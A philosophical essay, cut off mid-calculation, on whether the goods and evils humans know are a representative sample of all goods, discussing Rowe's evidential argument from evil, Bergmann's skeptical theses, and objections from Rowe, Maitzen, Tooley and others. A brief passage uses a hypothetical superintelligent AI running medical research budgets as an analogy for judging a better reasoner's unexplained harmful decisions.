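# Are the goods and evils humans know a representative sample of those a far greater mind could see?

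## What is the question, and why did it arise from the problem of evil?

The problem of evil is the difficulty of reconciling the suffering and wrongdoing in the world with the existence of a God who has unlimited power, complete knowledge and perfect goodness. People judge whether a harm was worth allowing by the goods and evils they can recognise, but a far greater mind might recognise many more. Much of the recent debate therefore depends on whether the goods and evils humans know are a representative sample of those such a mind could recognise. Someone with no interest in religion could ask the same question.

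Arguments from evil are either logical or evidential. A logical argument tries to show that God's existence contradicts the existence of evil. An evidential argument grants that both could exist but holds that certain facts about evil make God's existence unlikely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil*, evidential arguments differ by relying on an inductive step, in which people look carefully for a good reason why God would permit some evil, fail to find one, and conclude that there probably is none.

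### Rowe's two cases

The best-known evidential argument comes from the philosopher William Rowe, who published its most famous version in 1979. His first premise is that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented some intense suffering without losing a greater good or allowing something equally bad or worse. His second is that a wholly good being would prevent any suffering of that kind. He concluded that no being is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good. The conclusion follows from the premises, and most philosophers on both sides accept the second, though a growing number of theists question it. Whether the argument succeeds therefore usually depends on the first premise, that there is pointless or "gratuitous" suffering.

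Rowe supported it with two cases. In the first, known in the literature as E1, lightning starts a forest fire that traps and horribly burns a fawn, which lies in agony for several days before it dies. Rowe invented the fawn but thought such deaths were common. The second case, E2, is real. In Flint, Michigan, in the early hours of New Year's Day 1986, a man raped, beat and strangled the five-year-old daughter of the woman he lived with. Rowe took the case from the philosopher Bruce Russell, whose account was based on a newspaper report.

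E1 is a natural evil, which no human is responsible for, whereas E2 is a moral evil. Mammals have existed for at least 200 million years, as Graham Oppy points out in *Rowe's Arguments from Evil*, so there has been a very large amount of suffering like the fawn's. The explanations that believers often give for suffering are also hard to apply to either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* notes that neither victim suffered because of its own free choice, and that the suffering did not build a better character in either.

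In 1988 Rowe put his case as a step between two propositions, which in slightly simplified words are these:

P: No good we know of would morally justify an all-powerful, all-knowing being in permitting E1 or E2.

Q: No good at all would morally justify such a being in permitting E1 or E2.

Rowe held that P makes Q likely. If Q is true, the fawn's death and the girl's are both evils that a perfectly good God would have prevented, so God does not exist. Sennett (1993), in *The Inscrutable Evil Defense Against the Inductive Argument From Evil*, observes that the only real difference between P and Q is the phrase "we know of". The dispute is over what justifies dropping those three words. Rowe's 1979 paper had relied more on the variety and scale of suffering, and in 1996 he replaced the step from P to Q with an argument about probabilities. P and Q nevertheless remain the clearest statement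 of the disagreement.

Rowe defended P by considering known goods that are good in themselves, such as pleasure, happiness, love and the exercise of virtue. He argued that each of these goods either could be brought about by an all-powerful being without the burning or the murder, or is not good enough to justify permitting those evils. His definition of a known good was broad. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he took a person to know of a good if the person can conceive of it and recognise that it is good in itself, even if it has never happened. Eternal bliss after death therefore counts as a known good, although nobody clearly grasps what it would be like. Some theists reply with a theodicy, an account of the reasons God might have for allowing evil. If a theodicy succeeded for both cases, P would be false. Those who debate whether known goods are a representative sample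 mostly grant P and ask what follows from it.

### Goods, evils and what justifies

"Evil" covers much more here than it does in ordinary speech. A toothache is an evil, and so is an unjust law or an early death. Swinburne (1998), in *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, prefers the term "bad states of affairs", since it is odd to call a pain evil. A good is a possible state of affairs or property with positive value, and an evil is one with negative value. Neither has to come about, so the goods that might explain a death could include some that nobody has yet enjoyed. A known good is one that human beings have experienced, thought of or can now describe.

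A justifying good is one that would make it right for a given agent to permit a given evil. Rowe calls this feature "property J", and the prevention of a worse evil can have it too. Even a great good does not justify permitting an evil if the agent could have had the good without it. A net benefit may also fail to make permitting the evil right. Many people think an agent must not do certain things, however much good would come of them. If they are right about some act, no good, known or unknown, justifies that agent in doing it.

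### From a sample to a population

The step from P to Q has the form of an everyday generalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the reasoning of a gardener who grows many kinds of hot pepper, sees every year that none of them flowers in early spring, and concludes that no hot pepper does. The peppers in the garden are the sample, the group the gardener has examined, and all hot peppers are the population, the group the conclusion is about. In Rowe's case the sample is the known goods, the population is all the goods there are, and the property of interest is justifying God in permitting E1 or E2.

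The gardener's conclusion can be no better than the sample, and the gardener could learn little about other kinds of pepper from a garden of only habaneros. A sample is representative for a given property when that property is about as common in the sample as in the whole population. If 30 of the 100 peppers in a representative sample are red, then about 30 per cent of all peppers are red.

The definition has to mention a property, because a sample can be representative for one property and misleading for another. The philosophers Michael Bergmann and Michael Rea point out that a sample of humans can be representative for having a lung and unrepresentative for being Russian. Practically all of a thousand people on the streets of Lima have a lung, and so do practically all humans, so the sample is a good guide to that property. But perhaps none of the thousand is Russian, and anyone who concluded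 from this that no human is Russian would overlook more than 140 million people.

Like the observation about Russians, P covers only a sample. If Rowe is right, none of the known goods would justify God in permitting E1. The same may be true of all goods, as it would be if the property of justifying God were spread as evenly as lungs are. Or the goods with that property may be concentrated among those humans have never encountered. Counting known goods cannot settle which is true, however long the list. Some further reason is needed, and Rowe thought that ordinary inductive practice supplied one.

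Q also requires more than a rough match of proportions, because a single justifying good would make it false. If there were a million goods, for example, and ten of them would justify God in permitting E1, the justifying goods would make up 0.001 per cent of the total. A sample of a hundred known goods that included none of the ten would be representative by the definition above, because zero is very close to 0.001 per cent, but Q would still be false. So even someone who grants that known goods are representative has to explain why rare exceptions are unlikely.

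### What an all-powerful being needs, and what a limited one needs

*Skeptical Theism*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a father who has his child inoculated. The needle hurts, and pain is bad in itself, but nobody thinks worse of the father, because the inoculation protects the child against a serious disease. The pain is necessary in a practical sense, because the father has no better way to protect the child with the medicine available to him. A being with unlimited power could not offer that excuse, since it could make the child immune without a needle.

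An omnipotent being, in Swinburne's definition, can do anything whose description does not involve a contradiction. It could eliminate the stars, but it could not make a man exist and not exist at the same instant. Such a being needs an evil to bring about a good only if having the good without the evil would be contradictory. Langtry, in *Structures of Greater Good Theodicies*, therefore describes these theodicies as appeals to greater goods for which the evils, or God's permitting them, are logically necessary. The permission may be necessary even when the evil is not. If it is a great good that people choose freely between right and wrong, that good does not require anyone to commit a murder, but on one common view of freedom it does require God to leave a would-be murderer able to commit one.

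Few simple goods have connections of this kind. Swinburne, who defends theism, concedes that if thrills of pleasure were the only goods and stabs of pain the only evils, one person's slight toothache would be conclusive evidence against God. He looks instead to goods such as courage, loyalty and the power to shape one's own character, which he thinks nobody can have without a fair amount of suffering. A person can show courage, for instance, only when facing some danger or hardship.

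The fawn is a hard case because we can see no such connection. In *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, Rowe (2006) put the agony at five days and asked why an all-powerful being would need five, when it could have allowed four, or one, or made death instantaneous. Preventing the fire altogether would have been "child's play". A good that justified God in permitting all five days would have to be one that even an omnipotent being could not secure, or replace with an equal good, if the fawn suffered one day less.

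So the same good can justify one agent and not another. Immunity to a disease justifies the father in permitting the pain of the needle, but it would not justify God. It would no longer justify the father either if an equally good vaccine came as drops.

### The skeptical reply

Stephen Wykstra, who had attended a summer seminar that Rowe taught in 1982, published a reply in 1984 that grew into the position called skeptical theism. It is the view that human cognitive limits undermine arguments from unexplained evils to the non-existence of God. If God exists, God's reasons may well lie beyond what people can grasp, so a failure to find them is weak evidence that there are none. Bergmann puts this in terms of samples, saying that we have no good reason to think that the goods we know of are representative of the goods there are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a skeptical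 theist can claim to know that God would remove suffering if other things were equal, and deny only that people can tell whether other things are equal in a given case. The name is somewhat misleading, since the skeptical part does not imply that God exists. An atheist who accepts it loses one argument for atheism but can remain an atheist on other grounds. Bergmann and Howard-Snyder (2001), in *Reply to Rowe*, object that Rowe writes as if only theists rejected his argument, when many people who do not believe in God also find it unpersuasive.

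### The same question about a machine

Sennett distrusts the sample partly because, if God exists, the universe contains at least one being with superhuman intelligence and moral sensitivity, able to grasp what people cannot. An AI system that reasoned far better than the best humans would raise a similar doubt, if it also reasoned better about questions of value.

Suppose such a system manages a country's budget for medical research. It halts a promising trial, and several thousand patients die whom the treatment would have saved. People look for a good that would make up for the deaths and find none. They can then assert a counterpart of P, that no good we know of would justify the system in accepting this harm. May they conclude that no good at all would? If they may, human judgement has some weight even against a much better reasoner. If they may not, their failed search for a justification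 seems to give them no ground for calling the decision wrong, and they may have no other.

The machine differs from God in ways that change what the conclusion would mean. Perfect goodness is part of the hypothesis that Rowe is testing, so a pointless evil would show that God does not exist. People already know that the machine exists and want to find out whether its aims are good, so a harm without a justifying good would show that it had made a mistake or was pursuing the wrong ends. The machine is also limited, like the father with the needle. The deaths could be justified even if they were not logically necessary for some good, as long as the machine had no better means of achieving it. The machine therefore has more possible justifications than God has, some of them quite ordinary. For example, it might have moved the money to a second treatment that will save more people, for reasons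 that no human researcher had noticed.

In that example, people know the good and have missed only its connection with the harm. They are much like a chess novice who knows that the grandmaster wants to win but cannot see how a particular move helps, a comparison that comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The other possibility is that people do not know the good itself. Rowe allowed for both in 1979, when he wrote about the fawn. People could in principle trace a hidden connection once they had the explanation, as the novice can follow the rest of the game. With an unknown good, they might have the whole explanation and still not see why the result was worth anything.

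## What exactly do Bergmann's skeptical theses claim?

Michael Bergmann turned the two kinds of ignorance that Rowe allowed for, about goods and about their connections with evils, into general theses and added two more. He stated ST1 to ST3 in *Skeptical Theism and Rowe's New Evidential Argument from Evil* (2001), and ST4 in *Skeptical Theism and the Problem of Evil* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook. In slightly simplified words, they are these:

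ST1: We have no good reason to think that the possible goods we know of are a representative sample of all possible goods.

ST2: We have no good reason to think that the possible evils we know of are a representative sample of all possible evils.

ST3: We have no good reason to think the entailments we know of between possible goods and the permission of possible evils are a representative sample of all such entailments.

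ST4: We have no good reason to think that certain complex states of affairs really have the total value or disvalue we see in them.

The numbering varies in later work. In a 2012 version quoted by Jonback, Bergmann combined the thesis about goods with the one about evils, so the thesis about entailments became ST2.

### Four kinds of ignorance

ST1 concerns unknown goods. A dog enjoys food, warmth and company but has no idea of the good of understanding a mathematical proof. People know of many more goods than a dog does, but there may be others they don't know of, and one of these might justify an evil that no known good seems to justify.

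ST2 concerns unknown evils, which matter because someone can be justified in permitting one evil to prevent a worse one. A three-year-old knows what hunger and loneliness are but has no notion of bankruptcy. If the parents sell the family home to avoid bankruptcy, the child knows the home is gone but can't understand why they sold it.

ST3 concerns entailments, or necessary links. Forgiveness entails that somebody has done something to forgive, so not even an all-powerful being could have the forgiveness without the wrong. Other entailments may be harder to see. A pupil can know what right-angled triangles and squares are without noticing that the squares on the triangle's two shorter sides must add up to the square on the longest. Bergmann writes of the *permission* of evils because some goods, such as a free choice between right and wrong, require only that an agent leave an evil possible.

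ST4 concerns the size of goods and evils. A person could know every good and evil in a situation, and every link between them, and still misjudge how much they amount to. The death of a million people is far worse than the death of a thousand, but few people feel a difference nearly that large when they read the two numbers. Bergmann restricts the thesis to certain complex states of affairs, so it gives no reason to doubt that a mild headache is a small evil. Philosophers disagree about whether skeptical theism needs ST4. According to Rhoda's *Review of Skeptical Theism*, Chris Tucker set it aside as inessential, whereas E. J. Coffman based a rebuttal on it.

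The theses affect different parts of Rowe's argument. ST3 undermines his claim that God could have had certain known goods without the burning or the murder, since there may be a necessary connection that nobody has noticed. ST4 undermines his claim that the other known goods are too small to justify God. Some skeptical theists therefore reject P and say that a familiar good may justify God through an unfamiliar connection. ST1 and ST2 are more useful against the step from P to Q, because someone who grants that nothing we know of would justify God can still say that something we do not know of might.

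### Representative in what respect?

Bergmann is concerned with the property of figuring in a reason that could justify God in permitting the evils we see. Something can figure in such a reason without being the whole of it. For example, eternal bliss might justify God in permitting the fawn's agony only if some necessary link connects the two. Goods, evils and entailments can therefore all have the property. They can have it even if God does not exist, because the question is what *could* justify such a being. So Bergmann thinks that atheists should accept the theses too.

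Bergmann's theses question whether the goods we know are representative, but critics sometimes take him to doubt our idea of goodness itself. David O'Connor, for instance, attributed to skeptical theists the view that our concepts and measures of goodness may not fit an infinite being. Rea, in *Skeptical Theism and the “Too Much Skepticism” Objection*, calls that a far more radical claim than anything skeptical theists hold. People may understand what makes something good and still have come across few of the goods that exist, just as a botanist can know what a flower is and have seen only a few of the world's flowers.

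The four theses do not refute Rowe by themselves, since none of them is about what people may infer from a sample. Luis Oliveira, in *Skeptical Theism: A Panoramic Overview*, supplies the missing principle and calls it the Representativeness Constraint. Under this principle, we may generalise from the things we have observed only if we have good reason to think that they are representative of their kind in the relevant respect. Oliveira contrasts goods with iron. We have never known iron to float on water, and we may infer that no iron does, because we have reason to think that the iron we have observed is like the rest. Someone could accept all four theses and still defend Rowe by rejecting this principle.

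### What the theses leave open

Suppose someone has filled an urn in layers without telling us what colours are in it, and we take ten balls from the top, all of them white. We have no good reason to think these balls are representative, or that they are unrepresentative, because the lower layers may be white or black. Bergmann thinks we are in a similar position with goods. He does not assert that known goods are unrepresentative, that some unknown good justifies God in permitting the fawn's death, or that one probably does. Nor does he put the chances at one half.

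The theses are also open to revision. Jonback points out that if someone gave us a good reason to think that known goods were representative, we ought to change our minds. But while the theses stand, they apply very widely. Maitzen observes in *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism* that if they block an inference from the fawn's death, they block the inference from any amount of evil, however horrific.

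Rea also distinguishes Bergmann's view from the platitude that there may be goods we are unaware of. An opinion pollster knows that most voters were not in the sample but trusts the sample anyway. Accepting ST1 means giving up that trust in our sample of goods, which is much more controversial than admitting that some goods are unknown.

Skeptical theists also don't have to give up all judgements about what God may do. Rea thinks that it would be evil for God to permit a hundred people to burn alive in a furnace just so that someone else could enjoy a warm bath. The word "just" means that the bath is God's whole reason, so an unknown good can't make a difference. In the cases that Rowe describes, nobody knows the whole reason, or whether there is one.

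Maitzen instead objects that the theses make sense only if consequences settle what is right. He doubts that anyone could defend a version about duties. On the standard Kantian view, people can discover their duties by reflection alone, so the duties they have found should at least be representative of those they have. Rea replies, following Bergmann, that theories can give consequences some weight without making them decisive. That seems right, but it leaves a gap in the defence. A critic who thinks that God had an absolute duty to save the girl in Flint, whatever good might come of her death, does not need to generalise from known goods, so ST1 does not undermine that critic's argument. The critic does have to explain why God would have such a duty.

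### Why believe them?

Bergmann starts by contrasting the vastness of reality with the limits of the human mind. In his words, "it just doesn't seem unlikely" that our understanding of value "falls miserably short" of the truth about it. We would not expect creatures like us to have discovered everything of value, any more than we would expect dogs to.

People often trust a sample because it is large and randomly drawn, or because they have already charted the whole population and know what part of it the sample covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither is true of the goods we know. We know the goods that human bodies, senses and societies happen to make available, and nobody has charted the others. This is good evidence that two common reasons for trusting a sample are missing, but it does not show that every reason is missing. We generalize from the iron we know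 to iron elsewhere, even though nobody drew the known iron at random.

Perry Hendricks has tried to prove a related thesis with what he calls the Preclusion Argument. According to Simek (2025), in *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, Hendricks starts from the premise that for any event, we have no good reason to think that there are no hidden states of affairs connected to it. He infers that we have no good reason to think that the connected states of affairs we know of are representative in value, and applies this to evils such as the fawn's death. The premise is hard to deny, because nobody can trace all the effects of a forest fire. But the inference needs more support, because the pollster example shows that a sample isn't untrustworthy just because there are, or may be, unobserved cases. Hendricks's conclusion is also about the actual goods and evils connected with one event, whereas ST1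 and ST2 are about all possible goods and evils.

Bergmann also imagines a person whose greatest known pleasure is the absence of pain. When asked whether any pleasure could be worth a long and painful journey, this person goes through every pleasure they know, finds none good enough, and concludes that there is none. Most of us can see the mistake, but the person could not discover it by going over the same pleasures again.

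The example shows that a careful survey of known goods can go wrong, but not that ours has or how likely that is. We can tell that this person's sample is poor because we have enjoyed pleasures they have not, and nobody can look at the human sample in that way. The mere possibility of error is not enough, since we could also be wrong that iron sinks and are still entitled to believe it. Bergmann may reply that he has to show only that we have no good reason to think we differ from this person. But in that case, the example illustrates his thesis, and the real support for it comes from how people learned about goods.

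Rowe's broad definition of a known good creates another difficulty. Someone who knows the absence of pain can probably conceive of a pleasure much better than that without being able to imagine what it would be like. By Rowe's definition, that pleasure may be a known good. The person's mistake would then be to underestimate its value, so the example supports doubt about how valuable goods are better than it supports doubt about unknown goods.

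### Does the doubt spread to ordinary knowledge?

Many critics think that the theses prove too much. Some argue that they would leave us unable to make moral decisions. Bergmann and Rea reply that we can know what we ought to do without knowing all the reasons. Others argue that the theses would deprive us of much of our ordinary knowledge. In *Defenseless* (1996), Bruce Russell considers the possibility that God created the earth 100 years ago and made it look much older. We can see no reason for God to deceive us this way, but if that is no evidence that God has no reason, it seems we cannot use it to dismiss the possibility. Richard Gale raises a similar worry about a demon who deceives us about the world.

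An atheist can dismiss Russell's case because it requires a God, and a theist who trusts the search for reasons can dismiss it because there seems to be no reason for the deception. A theist who accepts Bergmann's theses can do neither and needs another answer. Fossils and old documents can't provide one, because in Russell's case God would have made those as well.

The reply that a good being never deceives fails, because deception can seem perfectly right, as in Maitzen's example of lying to a murderer about where to find the next victim. He traces the difficulty to Descartes, who held that God cannot be a deceiver because all deception comes from some defect. Maitzen replies that a defective *situation*, such as a murderer at the door, may call for deception by someone who has no defect. If people know as little about God's purposes as skeptical theists say, they cannot tell whether the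 human situation also calls for deception.

The charge can mean several things. Rea distinguishes the claim that anyone who accepts skeptical theism has reason to give up all their beliefs from the weaker claim that they have reason to give up most of them. A stronger claim is that everybody has such a reason, even people who reject skeptical theism. Rea thinks the critics mean only that skeptical theists who reflect on the consequences of their position have an unanswered reason to give up most of their beliefs.

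In his reconstruction of an argument by Ian Wilks, such people cannot deny that God exists and is able to deceive them thoroughly, and they cannot say that it would be evil for God to do so. But this does not give them any reason to suspect that God *is* deceiving them. Even if I may be unable to rule out that an honest friend has an excellent secret reason for lying to me about the time of a train, it can still be reasonable to go to the station.

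### Is the possibility live or remote?

Bergmann's reply to Russell and Gale depends on distinguishing remote possibilities from live ones. He regards a 100-year-old earth and a deceiving demon as remote possibilities, which nobody need take seriously without some special reason. But he thinks it is a live possibility that our knowledge of value is badly incomplete. He compares ST1 with a parallel thesis, H, which is roughly that we have no good reason to think the physical things we know of are representative of all physical things. A person can accept H and remain quite certain that there is a table in the room, just as someone can accept ST1 and remain quite certain that agony is bad.

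Thesis H shows that doubt about the extent of a subject need not become doubt about everything in it. It does less to show that the doubt about value is live. People have specific reasons for caution about physical things, such as the existence of regions of space that no instrument has reached. If the doubt about value deserves the same respect, there should be comparable reasons for it. The limits of human minds and the haphazard way people come to know goods are such reasons, so Bergmann does not simply assume that the possibility is live. A gap in our knowledge of value would also require only that there is more to know, whereas a 100-year-old earth would require an elaborate deception.

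But these reasons establish only that some goods are probably unknown to us, which few people would dispute. They do not show that the unknown goods might well differ from the known ones in the property that matters. For that claim, Bergmann relies largely on how things seem. It does not seem unlikely to him that our grasp of value is very poor, though it may seem unlikely to others. Rhoda reports an argument by Trent Dougherty that what matters is how plausible the skeptical claims seem compared with how pointless certain evils seem. If "live" means only that a possibility does not seem unlikely, someone to whom the fawn's death seems plainly pointless can set that appearance against Bergmann's.

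Maitzen attacks the claim that divine deception is remote. He says that no sane person believes in a deceiving demon, but plenty of people believe in a God who would be able to deceive us. For a theist, a being who could carry out the deception in Russell's story already exists, and the only uncertainty is whether God would have a reason to do it. Skeptical theists say that people are poor judges of God's reasons. This removes one of the usual grounds for treating a 100-year-old earth as a remote possibility, though it doesn't make it probable. The objection has no force against an atheist who accepts ST1 to ST4, because it depends on adding a belief in God to the theses.

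Theists have replied that they can know the earth is old without first ruling out divine deception, and Bergmann suggests that there are other ways to know such things. One version of the reply appeals to externalism, the view that a person can know something without having access to what makes it knowledge. If a person's senses are working reliably, they can know there is a tree in front of them even if they cannot prove that nobody is deceiving them. On a related view, people are justified in trusting their senses until they have evidence that something is wrong. Either reply may be enough to protect ordinary beliefs about trees and tables, and perhaps about the age of the earth.

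They give less protection to beliefs that depend on God's word. Many religious traditions teach that people know of an eternal afterlife, free of suffering, only because God has revealed it. Because there is no independent route to this belief, a skeptical theist has to explain why God could not have some unknown reason to mislead people about it. The doubt may also affect what believers infer from good events. Maitzen argues that if our grasp of value is too poor for us to doubt God's goodness on the basis of suffering, it is also too poor for us to affirm it on the basis of sudden cures and averted disasters.

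Nevin Climenhaga has recently argued that the doubt reaches the belief that God exists. Some skeptical theists, including Bergmann, say that we are in the dark about how likely the world's evils would be if God existed. But that likelihood is one of the figures that a person needs in order to work out how likely God's existence is, given those evils. Simek writes the calculation as follows, where T is the existence of God, E is all the evil we observe, and Pr(E|T) is the probability of E if T is true:

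Pr(T|E) = Pr(T) × Pr(E|T) / [Pr(T) × Pr(E|T) + Pr(not T) × Pr(E|not T)]

Suppose that God's existence is as likely as not before we consider evil, and that the evils we see have a probability of 0.5 if there is no God. If their probability given God is 0.01, then the probability that God exists, given those evils, is about 2 per cent. If it is 0.5, God's existence has a probability of 50 per cent, and if it is 1, about 67 per cent. Someone who could say only that the probability of the evils given God lies somewhere between 0 and 1 would have to allow that the probability of God's existence could be anywhere from 0 to about 67 per cent. Climenhaga concludes that such a person should be an agnostic.

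Skeptical theists could respond by claiming ignorance only about particular evils, such as the fawn's death, and allowing a rough estimate for the world's evils as a whole. Simek argues that this fails, because anyone who has no idea how likely each evil is, given that God exists, can have no idea how likely the whole collection is. A more promising response is to deny that the theses require complete ignorance about any of these probabilities. ST1 to ST4 are about whether our samples and our estimates of size are trustworthy, and a person might have other grounds for a rough idea of what God would do. But a skeptical theist who has grounds for saying that God would probably permit such evils must allow that a critic might have grounds for saying that God probably would not.

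## When may we infer from known goods to unknown ones?

Rowe thought that a critic did have such grounds, and that they came from ordinary induction. In *Ruminations about evil* (1991), he replied to Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher who defends theism. Rowe took Plantinga to object that we may infer Q from P only if we have good reason to think that a good with property J would be one we know of and can see to have J. Rowe answered that people constantly draw conclusions about unobserved things from observed ones. If we observe many As and all of them are Bs, we may believe that the As we have not observed are Bs too.

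A gardener who has never seen a hot pepper flower in early spring may infer that hot peppers don't flower then, without first showing that any early-flowering pepper would have ended up in the garden. Rowe thought that to require such proof was "simply to encourage radical skepticism concerning inductive reasoning in general".

He did not think such inferences were beyond criticism. Suppose the gardener learns that the local seed shop won't stock early-flowering peppers because frost kills the blossom. The garden would then have none even if they were common elsewhere, so the gardener should stop generalising from the garden.

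### Rowe's two criticisms

Rowe therefore distinguished two criticisms of the step from P to Q. In simplified words, they are these:

(A) You have no good reason to think that a good with property J would be one you know of.

(B) You have a reason to think that a good with property J would probably be one you do not know of.

Rowe rejected (A) because anyone could bring it against almost any generalisation. He accepted (B) as a proper challenge, since it depends on something specific to the case, like the news about the seed shop. He suggested that theists look for a reason of that kind.

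Wykstra addressed this question with an example that Rowe later retold. If Wykstra looks into his garage and sees no dog, he may conclude that there is no dog in it. But if he sees no fleas, he may not conclude that there are none, because he probably wouldn't see them even if they were there. Wykstra argued that God's reasons for permitting suffering are like the fleas. Rowe granted that God would understand goods beyond human understanding, but denied that God's reasons for permitting suffering would therefore probably be among them. Rowe's point seems right as far as it goes, since a professor of medicine may have a simple reason for giving a patient an injection even though she knows a great deal that the patient could not follow.

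Bergmann's position is closer to (A), because he says only that we lack a good reason to trust the sample. So if Rowe may dismiss (A), it can seem that he may dismiss Bergmann's position too.

But (A) requires more than a representative sample. A poll of 1,000 people can give a pollster good reason to believe that about 30 per cent of a country supports some party, but no reason to think that if just one voter in the country had written in his own name, that voter would be among the 1,000. So even if Rowe is right that (A) would rule out induction, he still needs to explain why we should trust this particular sample.

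### Random samples and charted populations

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, skeptical theists such as William Alston and Michael Bergmann distrust known goods as a guide to unknown ones because the known goods are neither a random sample nor drawn from a population whose makeup we know. Random selection helps because a thing's chance of being picked does not depend on whether it has the property being studied. Suppose that one variety of hot pepper in ten flowers in early spring, and a gardener picks 20 varieties at random from a very long list. The chance that all 20 flower later is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 per cent, so seeing no early flowers is some evidence that early-flowering varieties are rarer than one in ten. A gardener who plants 20 habaneros cannot make this calculation, because habaneros may all flower at the same time, in which case 20 of them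 provide hardly more information about other peppers than one does.

With a botanist's list of the main kinds of pepper, the gardener could get a representative sample without choosing at random, by planting a few of each kind. Nobody has such a list of goods. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston compares Rowe's inference to that of someone who has spent their life in an isolated forest and concludes that there is nothing on earth beyond it. The forest dweller may have searched the forest thoroughly, but has no idea how much of the earth it covers.

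A sample can mislead about one property and not another, so Rowe's inference depends on whether the way people come to know goods is related to property J. A good that could justify God in permitting a child's murder would have to be very great and have some necessary connection with the permission of that murder. Either feature might make the good harder for people to recognise. But eternal bliss is as great a good as anyone could ask for, and people thought of it long ago. A bias is therefore plausible but not established.

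Defenders of Rowe can point out that we expect iron to sink in water anywhere, although our sample of it is neither random nor charted. But we also know why iron sinks. It is neareight times as dense as water, and its density depends on how its atoms are built and packed, which, unlike the colour of pebbles, does not vary from place to place. The gardener likewise knows that peppers need warmth. Background knowledge of this kind supports many of the inferences that Rowe calls ordinary, but it is hard to find anything similar that would explain why no good could have property J.

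Rowe argues, reasonably, that we may sometimes trust a sample by default, without any reason to think it representative. People acquired their background knowledge by generalising from earlier samples, and at some point somebody must have generalised without such a reason. If that was never permissible, neither were the later generalisations that relied on it. It does not follow that we may go on trusting a sample after learning how it came about.

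### Is the demand circular?

Matthew Benton, John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs have questioned whether the idea of a representative sample adds anything to the debate. Hendricks sets out their argument and replies to it in *The Nature of Skeptical Theism*. They take the relevant property to be failing to justify God in permitting horrendous evils. If no known good justifies God, the known goods are representative only if no unknown good does either. Asking whether the sample is representative would then be the same as asking whether Q is true.

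If they are right, this helps Rowe. The skeptical theist says that we may infer Q from P only if we already have good reason to think the sample is representative. But if that means already having good reason to believe Q, nobody could learn anything new from a sample.

Hendricks answers that they have misread Bergmann and picked the wrong property. A simpler reply is to ask how the sample came about, not whether it matches the population. A pollster who selects voters at random has reason to trust the sample before seeing any answers, and that reason does not depend on who will win. A skeptical theist can ask for the same sort of reason to trust our sample of goods. Rowe could supply it without first proving Q, by showing that people's ways of discovering goods do not tend to miss those with property J.

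### Who has the burden of proof?

Philosophers disagree about whether the goods we know of are a representative sample. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tooley holds that we have good reason to think they are, Sennett holds that they are not, and Bergmann holds that we cannot tell. If Rowe is right about the burden of proof, Sennett has to defend his claim, and Bergmann's uncertainty is not enough to block the step from P to Q. If Bergmann is right, Rowe must first give good reason to think the sample is representative, as Tooley tries to do.

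We can test Rowe's rule on the urn filled in layers, with ten white balls taken from the top. Criticism (B) does not apply, since we have no reason to think that any black balls would be in the lower layers rather than the upper ones. Rowe's rule therefore seems to let us conclude that the rest of the balls are white. Most people would hesitate, and this would not make them radical skeptics, because they know that what is at the top of this urn may have little to do with what is at the bottom. They would be much more willing to generalise if someone had shaken the urn first.

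This suggests that Rowe's two criticisms leave out an important case. A person can have a positive reason to doubt that a sample is a good guide without any reason to think it errs in a particular direction. Such a doubt is specific to the sample, so it does not threaten induction in general as (A) does. The skeptical theist's best argument seems to rest on a doubt of this kind. We know roughly how people came to know goods, and we see nothing in that process that would be likely to make the goods they know a fair sample of all goods.

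This also makes the burden of proof less one-sided than either party suggests. Rowe may start by trusting the sample, and the skeptical theist has to give a reason to distrust it. Once the skeptical theist has described how people came to know goods, Rowe has to explain why that process doesn't make the sample less trustworthy. Such an explanation would be the kind of good reason that Jonback thinks should change our minds about Bergmann's theses.

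By 1996, when he made his argument about probabilities, Rowe had conceded that his defence of the inference from known goods to unknown ones was inadequate. In 2006 he wrote that the objections of skeptical theists had "somewhat diminished" his confidence in the inference. The objection he called crucial was that he had to assume known goods were representative, even though God would probably know of goods "beyond our wildest dreams".

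Rowe did argue that the objection undermines an inference many of its proponents make themselves. Christians often reason that a perfectly loving God will give the faithful eternal life, since they can think of no good that would justify withholding it. This inference has the same form as the one from P to Q. Rowe imagines that redeeming Satan and the other fallen angels would be a far greater good than saving human beings, and that God could not do both. Anyone who refuses to generalise from known goods in the case of the fawn cannot do so to rule out this possibility. The argument gives such believers a reason to treat the two cases alike, but it doesn't show anyone that known goods are a representative sample. It has no force against an atheist who accepts ST1.

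### The next good and all the others

Hendricks illustrates ST1 with Sam, who owns a 500-acre strawberry garden. She checks five acres and finds no rotten strawberries. Hendricks says that if Sam has no reason to think the other 495 acres resemble these five, she may not conclude that the garden probably has no rotten strawberries.

The example is convincing, but partly for a reason unrelated to biased samples. Suppose Sam had checked the same number of plants, chosen at random from all over the garden. She could then be fairly confident about the next plant she came to, but it would still be rash to conclude that none of the unchecked plants had a rotten strawberry.

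In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil*, Tooley agrees with Rowe that criticism (A) leads to a general skepticism about induction, but he thinks Rowe's statement about unobserved As is ambiguous. It could mean that we may believe of each unobserved A that it is a B, or that we may believe that all the unobserved As are Bs, which is a much stronger claim. Q is of the stronger kind, since a single good with property J would make it false.

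Tooley compares this to a very long statement of many parts joined by "and". Each part may be likely to be true even though the whole statement is very unlikely to be. For example, if the first 20 visitors to a museum were not born on 29 February, the next one probably wasn't either. But if 5,000 people visit that day, and birthdays are spread evenly through the calendar, the chance that at least one of them was born on 29 February is about 97 per cent.

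### Working out the figures

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, makes it possible to put numbers on Tooley's point. Suppose that before considering any goods, we treat every possible proportion of goods without property J, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. We then consider n goods and find that none of them has J. The probability that the next good lacks J is:

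(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If people know of 20 goods, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability is 21/22, or about 95 per cent. If the next good does lack J, we have 21 such goods, and the probability for the one after that is 22/23. To find the probability that several more goods all lack J, we multiply these fractions together:

21/22 × 22/23 × 23/24 × ...

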